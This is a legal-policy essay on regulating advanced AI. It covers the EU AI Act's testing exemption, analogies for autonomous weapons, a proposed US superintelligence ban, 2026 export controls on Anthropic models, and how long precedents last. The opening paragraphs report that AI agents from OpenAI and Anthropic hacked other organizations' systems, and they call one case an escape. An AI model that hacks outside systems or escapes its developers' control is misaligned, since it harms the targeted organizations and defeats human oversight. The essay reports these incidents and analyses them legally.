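
The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. This exemption makes sense for ordinary products, because a toy that never leaves the workshop cannot hurt a child. But in the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other organizations' systems, and the companies could describe this as testing.

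On July 31, two days before the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, its officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). By September, lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the EU should amend the law to cover models that companies are still testing (MLex, 2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month.

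The companies' critics can argue from the existing text that a developer that uses a model for its own work has put it into service, even if nobody else can buy it. They can also point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition. The companies have the simpler argument if the agents were taking part in a genuine test and the model was not yet in use.

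The other borrowed models would have covered the stage before release. A company needs permission before it builds a reactor or gives an experimental drug to its first volunteer, while product law mostly applies only once the maker is ready to sell. This difference could matter more than any other for a superintelligent system, which might be most dangerous before anyone has decided to release it.

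### Autonomous weapons and the choice of comparison

A country can borrow from more than one model. Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI, including a brain, a black box, an animal, a judge, a weapon and electricity. He grouped them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for or what effects it has. He also traced how a comparison can influence which technologies people invest in, what researchers study, which problems reach legislators, which solutions legislators consider and how courts interpret the resulting laws.

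Maas judges a metaphor by how well it suits a purpose and thinks none is simply wrong. He advises people to ask which features a metaphor highlights, which it hides and what other comparison they could have chosen. He also cautions against exaggerating the effect of metaphors. In the experiment on metaphors for crime, most people who read crime described as a virus still preferred law-and-order policies, though by a smaller majority than those who read it described as a beast.

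*Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof, 2018) shows how much can depend on the choice of analogy for systems that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The law of war requires soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians. If such a system counts as a weapon, it is lawful as long as soldiers can use it while following this rule. If it counts as a combatant, it must make the distinction itself, which such systems could not do in 2018.

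| Comparison | What the law of war provides | Why it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Rules on design and use | The system chooses its own targets |
| Combatant | Training, and punishment for crimes | People can switch off its independence or rewrite its software |
| Child soldier | A ban on recruiting children | The ban protects the children, and a machine needs no such protection |
| Animal | Almost nothing | There is little law to borrow |

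Crootof found that supporters and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons both switched between the first two comparisons when it suited them. She warns that all four comparisons imply that the weapon has a single body, though it might be a swarm of drones or a piece of malware. She concludes that lawmakers need new rules to supplement the old ones.

Other lawyers, such as Charles Dunlap, reply that strict enforcement of the existing law of war would protect people better than special rules for each new weapon. Crootof agrees that analogy is often enough. A self-driving truck can count as a vehicle for speed limits, and as a driver or an employee for deciding who pays for a crash. She objects to relying on analogy where no comparison captures the feature that matters.

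Even then, new law usually borrows from existing law. Crootof recommends standards for training these systems and for reviewing their legality before use. Armies already train soldiers and review weapons, so her proposal takes one tool from each of the comparisons she finds inadequate. This is a sensible way to use analogies, because lawmakers can judge whether each borrowed tool would work without needing the whole system to resemble a soldier or a gun.

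### The "analogy trap" and a fourth actor

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) criticises borrowed models more broadly, arguing that policymakers fall into an "analogy trap" when they classify AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. Each label brings its own rules, and in the resulting patchwork nobody addresses how much power AI systems have gained. The tests and certificates borrowed from nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines also assume that people can specify and contain the risks in advance. This is a problem for all three models, although accident investigation exists because regulators fail to foresee everything.

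A patchwork of rules can make sense when the rules address different questions. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give the example of Bitcoin, which American law treats as property for taxes and as a commodity for trading. The speed limit and liability for a crash likewise address different questions about Crootof's truck. A patchwork becomes a problem when two rules conflict or when no rule covers a serious risk, as may have happened with testing under the AI Act.

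They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" beside people, the state and enterprises. A system qualifies if others treat its outputs as decisions, must adjust their behavior to it and cannot easily bypass it. They do not claim that such a system is conscious or should be a legal person. They want to divide power among the four actors, following James Madison's design for the US Constitution.

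Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues thus replace one set of analogies with another. They defend the new category by noting that the law came to treat corporations and states as actors for practical reasons. But corporations and states act through people, whom courts can question and punish. Madison's design also relied on officials who would defend the powers of their own offices. Nobody knows whether a superintelligent system would try to keep its powers, extend them or hand them back.

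The test for an actor is also so broad that a traffic light would pass it. Drivers adjust their behavior to the light, treat red as a decision and cannot lawfully bypass it, yet traffic lights require no new constitutional theory. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues add further qualities, such as opacity and the ability to coordinate many people, which narrow the category but leave its boundary unclear.

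The paper acknowledges that its framework does not settle who should answer for harm. This is a serious gap, because a company might try to avoid liability by arguing that its product is an actor in its own right. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot and lost. A legislature could adopt several of the paper's practical suggestions while still classing AI systems as products. These include expiry dates for an AI system's authority, auditors with the power to demand documents, and a ban on AI decisions in criminal sentencing.

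## How existing doctrine would treat laws on superintelligence

Legislators can model superintelligence laws on those for nuclear power or medicine, but courts could still strike them down. Judges reviewing such laws would have more precedents than in a dispute over what a superintelligent system did, because courts have already ruled on federal power over new machines, licenses for software and secrecy about hydrogen bombs.

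Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use existing cases to examine two measures that stop short of a ban: a license that developers would need before releasing a model, and government secrecy for dangerous AI research. They think both could be lawful if Congress drafts them carefully, but expect secrecy to face the stricter test. A note accompanying *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025), the same project under another title, calls the analysis a starting point.

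### The proposed ban

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issues safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval, in effect a license, to deploy such systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

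The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives a wider definition, which covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that equaled people across that range without surpassing them would therefore be illegal. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system.

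*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in Reason, quotes the bill as introduced. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, including systems that a company uses only internally.

### Congress's power over commerce

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and none is specific to computers. The most relevant is the power to regulate commerce among the states, which the Supreme Court applied to a new technology, the telegraph, in *Pensacola Telegraph Co. v. Western Union* (1877). In 1866 Congress had let telegraph companies build lines along post roads. Later that year Florida gave one company the sole right to run telegraphs in two counties, and the company sued to keep Western Union out.

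In *Pensacola Telegraph Co. v. Western Union Telegraph Co.*, the Supreme Court ruled for Western Union. Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that Congress's powers "keep pace with the progress of the country", extending from the horse to the stagecoach, the steamboat, the railroad and the telegraph. All of these served business between states, so it didn't matter that some were invented after the Constitution was adopted. AI companies sell access to their models over networks that carry data between states, as the telegraph carried messages, so the precedent fits them well.

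A system that a company builds and uses only in its own data center is a harder case, because the company sells nothing. The best precedent is *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), in which the Court let Congress ban homegrown medical marijuana that nobody sold, because growing it could affect the national market. A developer might cite *United States v. Lopez* (1995), which struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because having a gun there was not an economic activity. But training an advanced model requires huge purchases of chips and electricity, so it resembles growing marijuana much more than it resembles having a gun near a school.

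The sponsors aim to protect humanity rather than trade, but that would not weaken their case. Congress has used the commerce power for noncommercial ends since at least 1903, when the Supreme Court upheld a ban on carrying lottery tickets across state lines.

### Software and model weights as speech

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle as both a paper and source code, the form of a program that people write and read. He argued that the license requirement was a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication. A federal trial judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999.

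The appeals panel in *Bernstein* left open whether object code, the version of a program that machines run, is protected, though Mark and Scher read the decision as denying it protection. The panel also stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. The full appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules, so the opinion binds no court.

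Two other appeals courts soon considered whether code is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that what a program does can justify regulating it. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a hacker magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court agreed that the program was partly speech, but applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs rather than the information it conveyed to readers. Under that standard, it upheld an order to remove the program.

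A trained model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can understand by reading them. Mark and Scher therefore think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. That is a reasonable guess, but *Corley* did not make protection depend on whether a person could follow each instruction, and researchers publish weights for others to study. If a court protected weights, *Corley* would still let Congress regulate what the weights can do.

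Barthold (2026), of the technology policy group TechFreedom, argues for much stronger protection in *AI + 1A*. Like FIRE in the *Garcia* case, he relies on the rights of users and developers, and he treats choices about training and guardrails as editing. He also cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court threw out a bookseller's conviction for having an obscene book in his shop. The Court reasoned that if sellers had to answer for every book, they would stock fewer, and the public would have less to read. Barthold concludes that the government can't get around users' rights by pressuring AI companies.

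This argument is strong against the laws Barthold mainly has in mind, such as bans on chatbot companions for minors or on AI-provided expert advice, but weaker against a ban on dangerous abilities. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes the bill's target as "machines humans cannot control", a description that does not depend on what the machines write. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore where prostitution was taking place, because the state was acting against the prostitution and not the books. A developer could fairly reply that a shop can sell books without prostitution, whereas a model may use the same weights to write an essay and to break into a computer.

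Users would also have to overcome *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut down in the United States, where it had 170 million users. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and unanimously upheld the law, giving weight to Congress's judgment about the security risk. Barthold thinks the decision quickly proved embarrassing, but it is the nearest precedent for a law that takes away a popular means of communication on security grounds. Unlike the TikTok law, a ban on superintelligence would affect every supplier, but people would keep all the weaker models.

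In The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?*, the computer scientist Jeremy Straub argues that limits on AI-generated content are "content-based" and so presumptively invalid. This takes the legal term too literally. A law is content-based if it depends on the subject or message of speech, and a rule about which machines people may use to speak usually applies regardless of either.

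### A license to release a model

Even if releasing a model is speech, the government can sometimes require approval first. The main precedent is another film case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore theater owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Supreme Court struck down the procedure because it could take too long. It held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time and, to stop a film, must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. The court must then rule promptly.

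Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a license for AI models under this line of cases if it has suitable procedures. One difficulty is the burden of proof, which reactor licensing puts on the company and *Freedman* puts on the government. A licensing law could shift the burden to the government only for decisions about releasing a model. Alternatively, the law's defenders could argue that *Freedman* doesn't apply because the examiner tests what a model can do and does not judge its message.

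The length of the review would also be a problem, since testing a model's abilities may take weeks, while a censor can watch a film in an afternoon. A license to train a model would be easier to defend than a license to release one, because the developer has nothing to publish before the model is trained.

Mandatory testing is a milder option. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarizes a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. The bill would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models, and companies that refused would owe at least $1 million a day.

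The conditions attached to a license could matter more than the license itself. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of documents that set a model's values raises First Amendment problems. A court would probably uphold a condition that a model must accept shutdown, because it concerns control of a machine, but it would strike down a condition that a model must praise the government.

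### Secret research and the hydrogen bomb

Scientists can keep their own work secret without raising any constitutional question. Mark and Scher write that in 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a finding that graphite would make a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists mismeasured graphite and chose heavy water instead, but could never get enough of it.

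Forced secrecy is a different issue, which came up in 1979 when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The Atomic Energy Act treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, including a private citizen. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren blocked publication because he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster.

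Warren's order is the closest precedent for stopping an AI researcher from publishing, but it is weak. He was a trial judge, and no appeals court ruled on the order before others published the same information and the government dropped the case. The magazine printed the article that November. The case shows that a judge may grant such a restraint when the possible harm is extreme, but that the restraint may fail if several people can work out the secret.

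The Supreme Court sets a demanding standard for orders that block publication. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher conclude that the government would have to show a threat that is "direct, immediate, and irreparable". Irreparable harm may be the easiest part to argue about superintelligence. A paper describing a better training method would lead to harm only if someone used it to build a system, the system was dangerous and nobody stopped it, so the harm would be neither direct nor immediate. Judge Warren could also point to hydrogen bombs that had already exploded in tests, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligent system.

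Mark and Scher suggest that courts may give research by companies less protection than research by universities. This seems doubtful, because the lower protection for commercial speech mainly applies to advertising, and a technical paper is not an advertisement. Consent is a more promising basis for restricting publication. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former intelligence officer had agreed to let the CIA review his writing but published a book without submitting it. The Court made him give up his profits. Congress could require similar agreements from researchers who accept government money or use government computers, though this would not cover researchers who need neither.

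### Whether the ban is too vague

A criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. Reason reports that the Sanders bill defines a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first trait listed is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but does not define it.

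Reason's main complaint is that the ban would cover AI that companies already use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on some tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. Whether that is "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the ban's sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

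If the sponsors are right, this is an objection to the bill's breadth. A company whose model clearly has a forbidden trait has fair warning, even if the ban is unwise. Vagueness is a better objection for products that only arguably have such a trait, such as a coding assistant that saves researchers an hour a day.

The closest precedent is *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a provision imposing longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how risky it was. A law covering AI that "could lead to" superintelligence would likewise require a guess about events that have not happened. But the Court did not object to laws that require judges to assess how risky a person's actual conduct was, and a court could test whether a particular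 model automates research.

Courts also tolerate more uncertainty in rules for businesses, which can hire lawyers or ask the regulator, but they tolerate less when the penalty is prison. Reason objects that the bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Requiring at least recklessness still helps the bill against a vagueness challenge, because it protects developers who are careful and make an honest mistake. A judge could also strike out "could lead to" and keep the list of traits. The result would depend heavily on the final wording. Casar has already suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, though it would have to define that term.

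### Property and fair procedure

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered owners to cut down red cedar trees that carried a disease dangerous to nearby apple orchards. The Supreme Court held that the state did not have to pay for the trees, because it could choose to destroy one kind of property to save another. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court had denied compensation to a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value when Kansas banned alcohol.

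A developer that had to delete a superintelligent system would be in much the same position as the cedar owners. It could point out that the cedar disease was real and visible, while officials would be predicting what the system might do. It might also have lost billions of dollars, but neither decision depended on the size of the loss. The answer would change if the department kept a copy for its own use, because in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Court required payment when the government took part of a farmer's raisin crop to control the market.

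The Fifth Amendment also requires the federal government to give owners fair procedure. Mark and Scher discuss this duty mainly under the Fourteenth Amendment, which places a similar one on the states. They advise Congress to specify when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because a company hoping for a license has a weaker claim to a hearing than a company that already holds one.

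The government must still follow fair procedures when it acts on national security grounds. In *Ralls* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon should have been shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to answer it.

### Old statutes and new technology

Waite's remark about the progress of the country was about Congress's constitutional powers. An agency has only the powers Congress gave it by statute, and these do not grow in the same way. A court may read old words narrowly, as in *McBoyle*, where the Supreme Court held that a law on stolen vehicles did not cover airplanes. Broad wording can produce the opposite result, as in 2007, when the Court held that greenhouse gases counted as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, though few legislators had been thinking of them.

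Two more recent rulings make it harder for agencies to stretch old statutes. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) rejected the EPA's plan to shift the country's power plants away from coal, which relied on a seldom-used part of the Clean Air Act. The Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges now decide which reading is best.

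In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a 1977 emergency law allowing presidents to "regulate" imports does not let them impose tariffs. Six justices agreed on the result, but only three relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought the law's ordinary meaning was enough to decide the case. The dissenters argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs. These disagreements leave the doctrine's force uncertain when an agency invokes national security.

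An agency that tried to license all advanced AI under an existing consumer or energy law would therefore probably lose. Mark and Scher agree and say that Congress would have to pass a new law, though they worry that agency rulemaking is too slow for AI. Congress could leave many details to the new department. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a broad grant of power to fund telephone and internet service because Congress had given the agency enough guidance.

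### The June 2026 export controls

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Reuters (2026), Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy them. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

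Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce regularly uses letters of this kind to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. A restriction on every foreigner in the world, however, was unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two other new features of the controls. Commerce controlled the model itself, whereas earlier rules had covered weights or source code. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill to extend its authority to remote access was pending in Congress.

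The government had a fair argument that it could control the models, because the 2018 export law lets Commerce control "emerging" technologies, a term that can cover new ones. Its argument that it could control access to them was much weaker. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would not defer to Commerce's new reading of the law, and the department's own earlier advice would count against it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also questioned whether the government could control mere use. However, the 2018 law exempts most export decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a challenger has to show that an order exceeded the department's powers or violated the Constitution.

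Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23. The company asked a court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026), arguing that it went beyond the export law (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Three days later, Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls altogether (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026), citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

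The restrictions lasted 18 days, which made a ruling on their legality much less likely. A company that depends on regulators' goodwill may also prefer negotiating to suing. A June 18 letter to Lutnick, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), called the order a significant new application of export powers. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

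Informal controls may be even harder to challenge. Mayer Brown notes that on June 26 another developer limited the release of its new models at the government's request. In September, a watchdog group sued for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for advanced AI (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

Another dispute from 2026 did produce a ruling. In February and March, during a fight over how the military could use Anthropic's models, the government declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin, who also has the *Mobley* case, struck down the designation on August 27 as a violation of the company's constitutional rights. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court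 for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the evidence behind the government's actions "slim". Judges will thus examine a security claim about AI when a case reaches them. But this case concerned retaliation against one company, so it is weak evidence of how courts would treat a general safety law.

### Answered, framed and barely touched

The table sorts the main questions by how far existing cases answer them.

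| Question | Closest precedent | Shared feature | Main difference | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can Congress ban or license advanced AI under its commerce power? | *Pensacola Telegraph*, *Raich* | A national business | Some systems would never leave the company | Largely answered: yes |
| Must it pay for systems it orders destroyed? | *Miller v. Schoene* | Destroying property to protect others | The harm is a prediction | Largely answered: probably not |
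| Can an agency license all models under an old law? | *West Virginia*, *Learning Resources* | A sweeping power from old words | Security laws may get more leeway | Largely answered: probably not |
| Are weights speech? | *Bernstein*, *Corley* | Publishing software | People cannot read weights | Framed |
| Can a license delay a model's release? | *Freedman* | Approval before release | The test is of abilities, not messages | Framed |
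| Is the ban too vague? | *Johnson* | A guess about risk | A list of traits and expert defendants | Framed |
| Can officials keep AI research secret? | *Progressive* | Dangerous technical knowledge | The danger is indirect and unproven | Framed, with weak authority |
| How much proof of an unprecedented danger is enough? | *Baltimore Gas* | Predictions at the edge of science | Nobody may be able to check the prediction | Barely touched |

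In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that told licensing boards to assume permanent storage of nuclear waste would release no radiation, though no permanent site existed. The Court said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". A department that refused to license a superintelligent system would rely heavily on the decision.

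The commission's engineers could explain their assumption, and other experts could criticize it. Suppose the new department refuses a license because its own AI system has classified a model as dangerous, and no human can follow the reasons. Since 1983 the Court has also required agencies to explain rationally how the evidence supports their decision. A judge would have to decide whether a reliable but incomprehensible warning counts as an explanation. Accepting it would leave the developer with no real way to contest the refusal, but rejecting it might force the department to approve a system that its best evidence shows to be dangerous.

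## How long first rulings last

The first ruling on an incomprehensible warning about an AI model could affect later cases, whichever way the judge decides. Other courts may ignore a trial judge's decision, but a Supreme Court ruling lasts until the justices overrule it or, if it interprets a statute, Congress changes that statute.

Stare decisis promotes predictability and equal treatment, and it saves the expense of arguing settled questions again, as Justice Elena Kagan noted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015). She also acknowledged the drawback: "Respecting stare decisis means sticking to some wrong decisions." Correct decisions don't need the doctrine, because a later court would reach the same result anyway.

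When FIRE asked for an early appeal in the *Garcia* chatbot case, it warned that first decisions about new technologies can become "defaults" for decades. Its example is *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the first appeals court ruling on Section 230, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The court read the law as granting broad immunity, even to a service that knows the material is unlawful. Hundreds of courts adopted that reading, and in 2023 the Supreme Court declined an opportunity to review it.

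FIRE approves of *Zeran*, so the example shows that first rulings last, not that they are mistaken. The Richmond appeals court that decided the case binds only federal courts in its region. Its reading spread because judges elsewhere found it persuasive and companies built their businesses around it. Social scientists call it path dependence when an early choice lasts because later choices build on it.

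### When the Supreme Court overrules itself

The Supreme Court says it needs a "special justification" to overrule a decision, beyond believing the decision was wrong. The factors it lists for deciding whether to overrule vary from case to case. *Janus* (2018) ended a 41-year-old rule that let public-sector unions charge fees to workers who had not joined, according to SCOTUSblog. *Ramos* (2020) rejected a 1972 decision that let states convict people without a unanimous jury. *Dobbs* (2022) ended the constitutional right to abortion that the Court had recognized in 1973. The table shows which factors the main opinion listed in each case.

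| Factor | *Janus* | *Ramos* | *Dobbs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the earlier reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether courts can apply the rule in practice | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fit with the rest of the law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developments since the decision | Yes | Legal ones only | No |
| How far people have relied on the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nature of the error | No | No | Yes |

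A change in technology fits most easily under later developments, the factor the three opinions treat least consistently. An older list of factors, in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), expressly included changed facts. Johnson, in the UC Davis Law Review, quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron on when courts follow precedent: "No one really knows when or why." Hoyer (2026) points out that it is unclear whether stare decisis is even law, since the Court has sometimes called it a policy judgment.

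### Why rulings on statutes are harder to overturn

Stephen Kimble patented a toy that shoots foam string from the palm like Spider-Man's webs. Marvel, which owns the character, agreed to pay him 3 percent of its sales of a similar toy, with no end date. It then discovered a 1964 decision, *Brulotte*, which bars royalties for using an invention after its patent expires. Kimble asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Brulotte*, and most economists and scholars who had studied the question agreed that the decision's economic reasoning was poor.

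The Court kept the rule. Kagan did not dispute the economics, but *Brulotte* interpreted a statute, so its critics could ask Congress to change it. Congress had repeatedly amended the patent laws and had rejected bills that would have replaced the rule. Related decisions were still good law, and courts found *Brulotte* easy to apply. Nobody knew how many companies had relied on it in their contracts, but Kagan thought even a reasonable possibility of reliance was a reason to keep the rule.

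A first ruling on AI could therefore be harder for the Court to undo if it interprets a statute than if it interprets the First Amendment, as Levi would also expect. But Kagan noted an exception for antitrust law, where Congress used broad terms and expected judges to revise their meaning as economic knowledge improved. Copyright lawyers could make a similar argument about fair use, since the House committee behind the 1976 copyright law wrote that it did not want to freeze the doctrine "during a period of rapid technological change".

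### *Wayfair*: a tax rule from the age of catalogs

In *Bellas Hess* (1967), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a mail-order company collect sales tax from buyers in that state unless the company had a physical presence there, such as a store or a salesperson. Buyers still owed the tax, but few paid it. In *Quill* (1992), the Court kept the rule, though it admitted that it might have decided differently if the question had been new. Three justices, including Anthony Kennedy, relied on stare decisis alone.

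South Dakota has no income tax and depends heavily on sales tax. In 2016 it passed a law meant to bring the question back to the Court. The law required out-of-state sellers to collect the tax if, in a year, they delivered more than $100,000 of goods or services into the state or made at least 200 separate sales there. The state conceded that *Quill* made the law invalid, and the state's supreme court ruled against it for that reason.

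In *South Dakota v. Wayfair, Inc.* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled both earlier decisions by five votes to four. Kennedy, now writing for the majority, argued that the rule had been wrong from the start because it treated similar businesses differently. A furniture seller with a small warehouse in South Dakota had to collect tax on everything it sold there, while one with a website and a large warehouse just over the Nebraska border did not.

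The internet had made this mistake more costly. Fewer than 2 percent of Americans had internet access in 1992, compared with about 89 percent by 2018. Estimates of the states' yearly losses had risen from at most $3 billion to between $8 billion and $33 billion. The rule was also no longer clear. Massachusetts had proposed treating an app on a customer's phone, or a small file that a website stores in a browser, as physical presence.

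Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that *Bellas Hess* was wrong but would have kept it. He argued that online commerce had developed under the rule, so Congress should decide whether to change it. More than 10,000 jurisdictions levy sales taxes, and small sellers would struggle with the details of their rules. Illinois, for example, taxes Snickers as candy but Twix as food, because Twix contains flour. He added that states already collected about 80 percent of the tax revenue at stake, and that three bills on the subject were pending in Congress.

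Kennedy replied that the Court should not ask Congress to fix the Court's own constitutional mistake. He gave little weight to the sellers' reliance on the old rule because much of their advantage came from customers who failed to pay tax they owed.

Kennedy and Roberts both cited the growth of online commerce, Kennedy to show that the mistake had become expensive and Roberts to show that correcting it had become risky. A mistaken first ruling on AI could create the same dilemma. If it let companies sell a dangerous kind of system without safety checks, wider use would increase both the harm and the number of businesses that depended on the ruling. But *Wayfair* doesn't show that new technology alone is enough to overturn a precedent, because the majority thought the rule had been wrong even before the internet.

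### Comparing the intervals

The table compares how long the Supreme Court took to rule on several technologies and to reverse the rulings it later rejected.

| Subject | Starting point | First ruling | Reversal | Years to first ruling | Years to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps | First telephone exchanges, 1878 | *Olmstead*, 1928 | *Katz*, 1967 | 50 | 39 |
| Film | First paying audiences, 1895 | *Mutual Film*, 1915 | *Burstyn*, 1952 | 20 | 37 |
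| Sales from out of state | Mail order, long established | *Bellas Hess*, 1967 | *Wayfair*, 2018 | Not comparable | 51 |
| The web | Open to the public, 1991 | *Reno*, 1997 | None | 6 | None |
| Phone location records | First US cellular service, 1983 | *Carpenter*, 2018 | None | 35 | None |

By late 2026, the largest AI developers were releasing major models every few weeks or months. A developer that released one every three months would release 156 models in the 39 years between *Olmstead* and *Katz*. A first ruling can also come late. The Court decided *Chatrie* seven years after the robbery and eleven months after Google moved the data off its servers.

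These figures show that a ruling the Court later rejects can last for decades. Three reversals are too few to show how long a typical mistake lasts, and lawyers remember these three because the Court reversed itself. The last column omits mistakes that nobody has corrected, which would raise the average, and lower-court errors that higher courts soon fixed, which would reduce it.

The first interval depends heavily on the starting point. Counting from the first iPhone in 2007 instead of the first cellular service shortens the interval before *Carpenter* from 35 years to 11. Model releases are also an imperfect measure of legal change, because a new model matters to an old ruling only if it alters a fact the ruling depended on, such as whether a human can follow the system's reasoning.

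### Narrow rulings

Courts can limit the damage from a mistake by deciding less. Cass Sunstein, who advises judges to move in small steps, calls this minimalism. The U.S. Supreme Court took this approach in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), where it repeated a warning from Justice Felix Frankfurter. He wrote in a 1944 case about taxing an airline that courts facing the "totally new problems" of airplanes and radio should not "embarrass the future".

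The Supreme Court justices in the TikTok case also had reason to be cautious because they had little time. TikTok asked for help on December 16, 2024, and the Court ruled on January 17, 2025, two days before the law took effect. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that he could offer only tentative observations after a fortnight of work. The Court did not decide whether fear of hidden manipulation of users' feeds could justify the law, and it said that a law aimed at any other company would need a separate inquiry. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the Court should have held that the First Amendment applied, rather than assuming it, because earlier cases had already established that it did.

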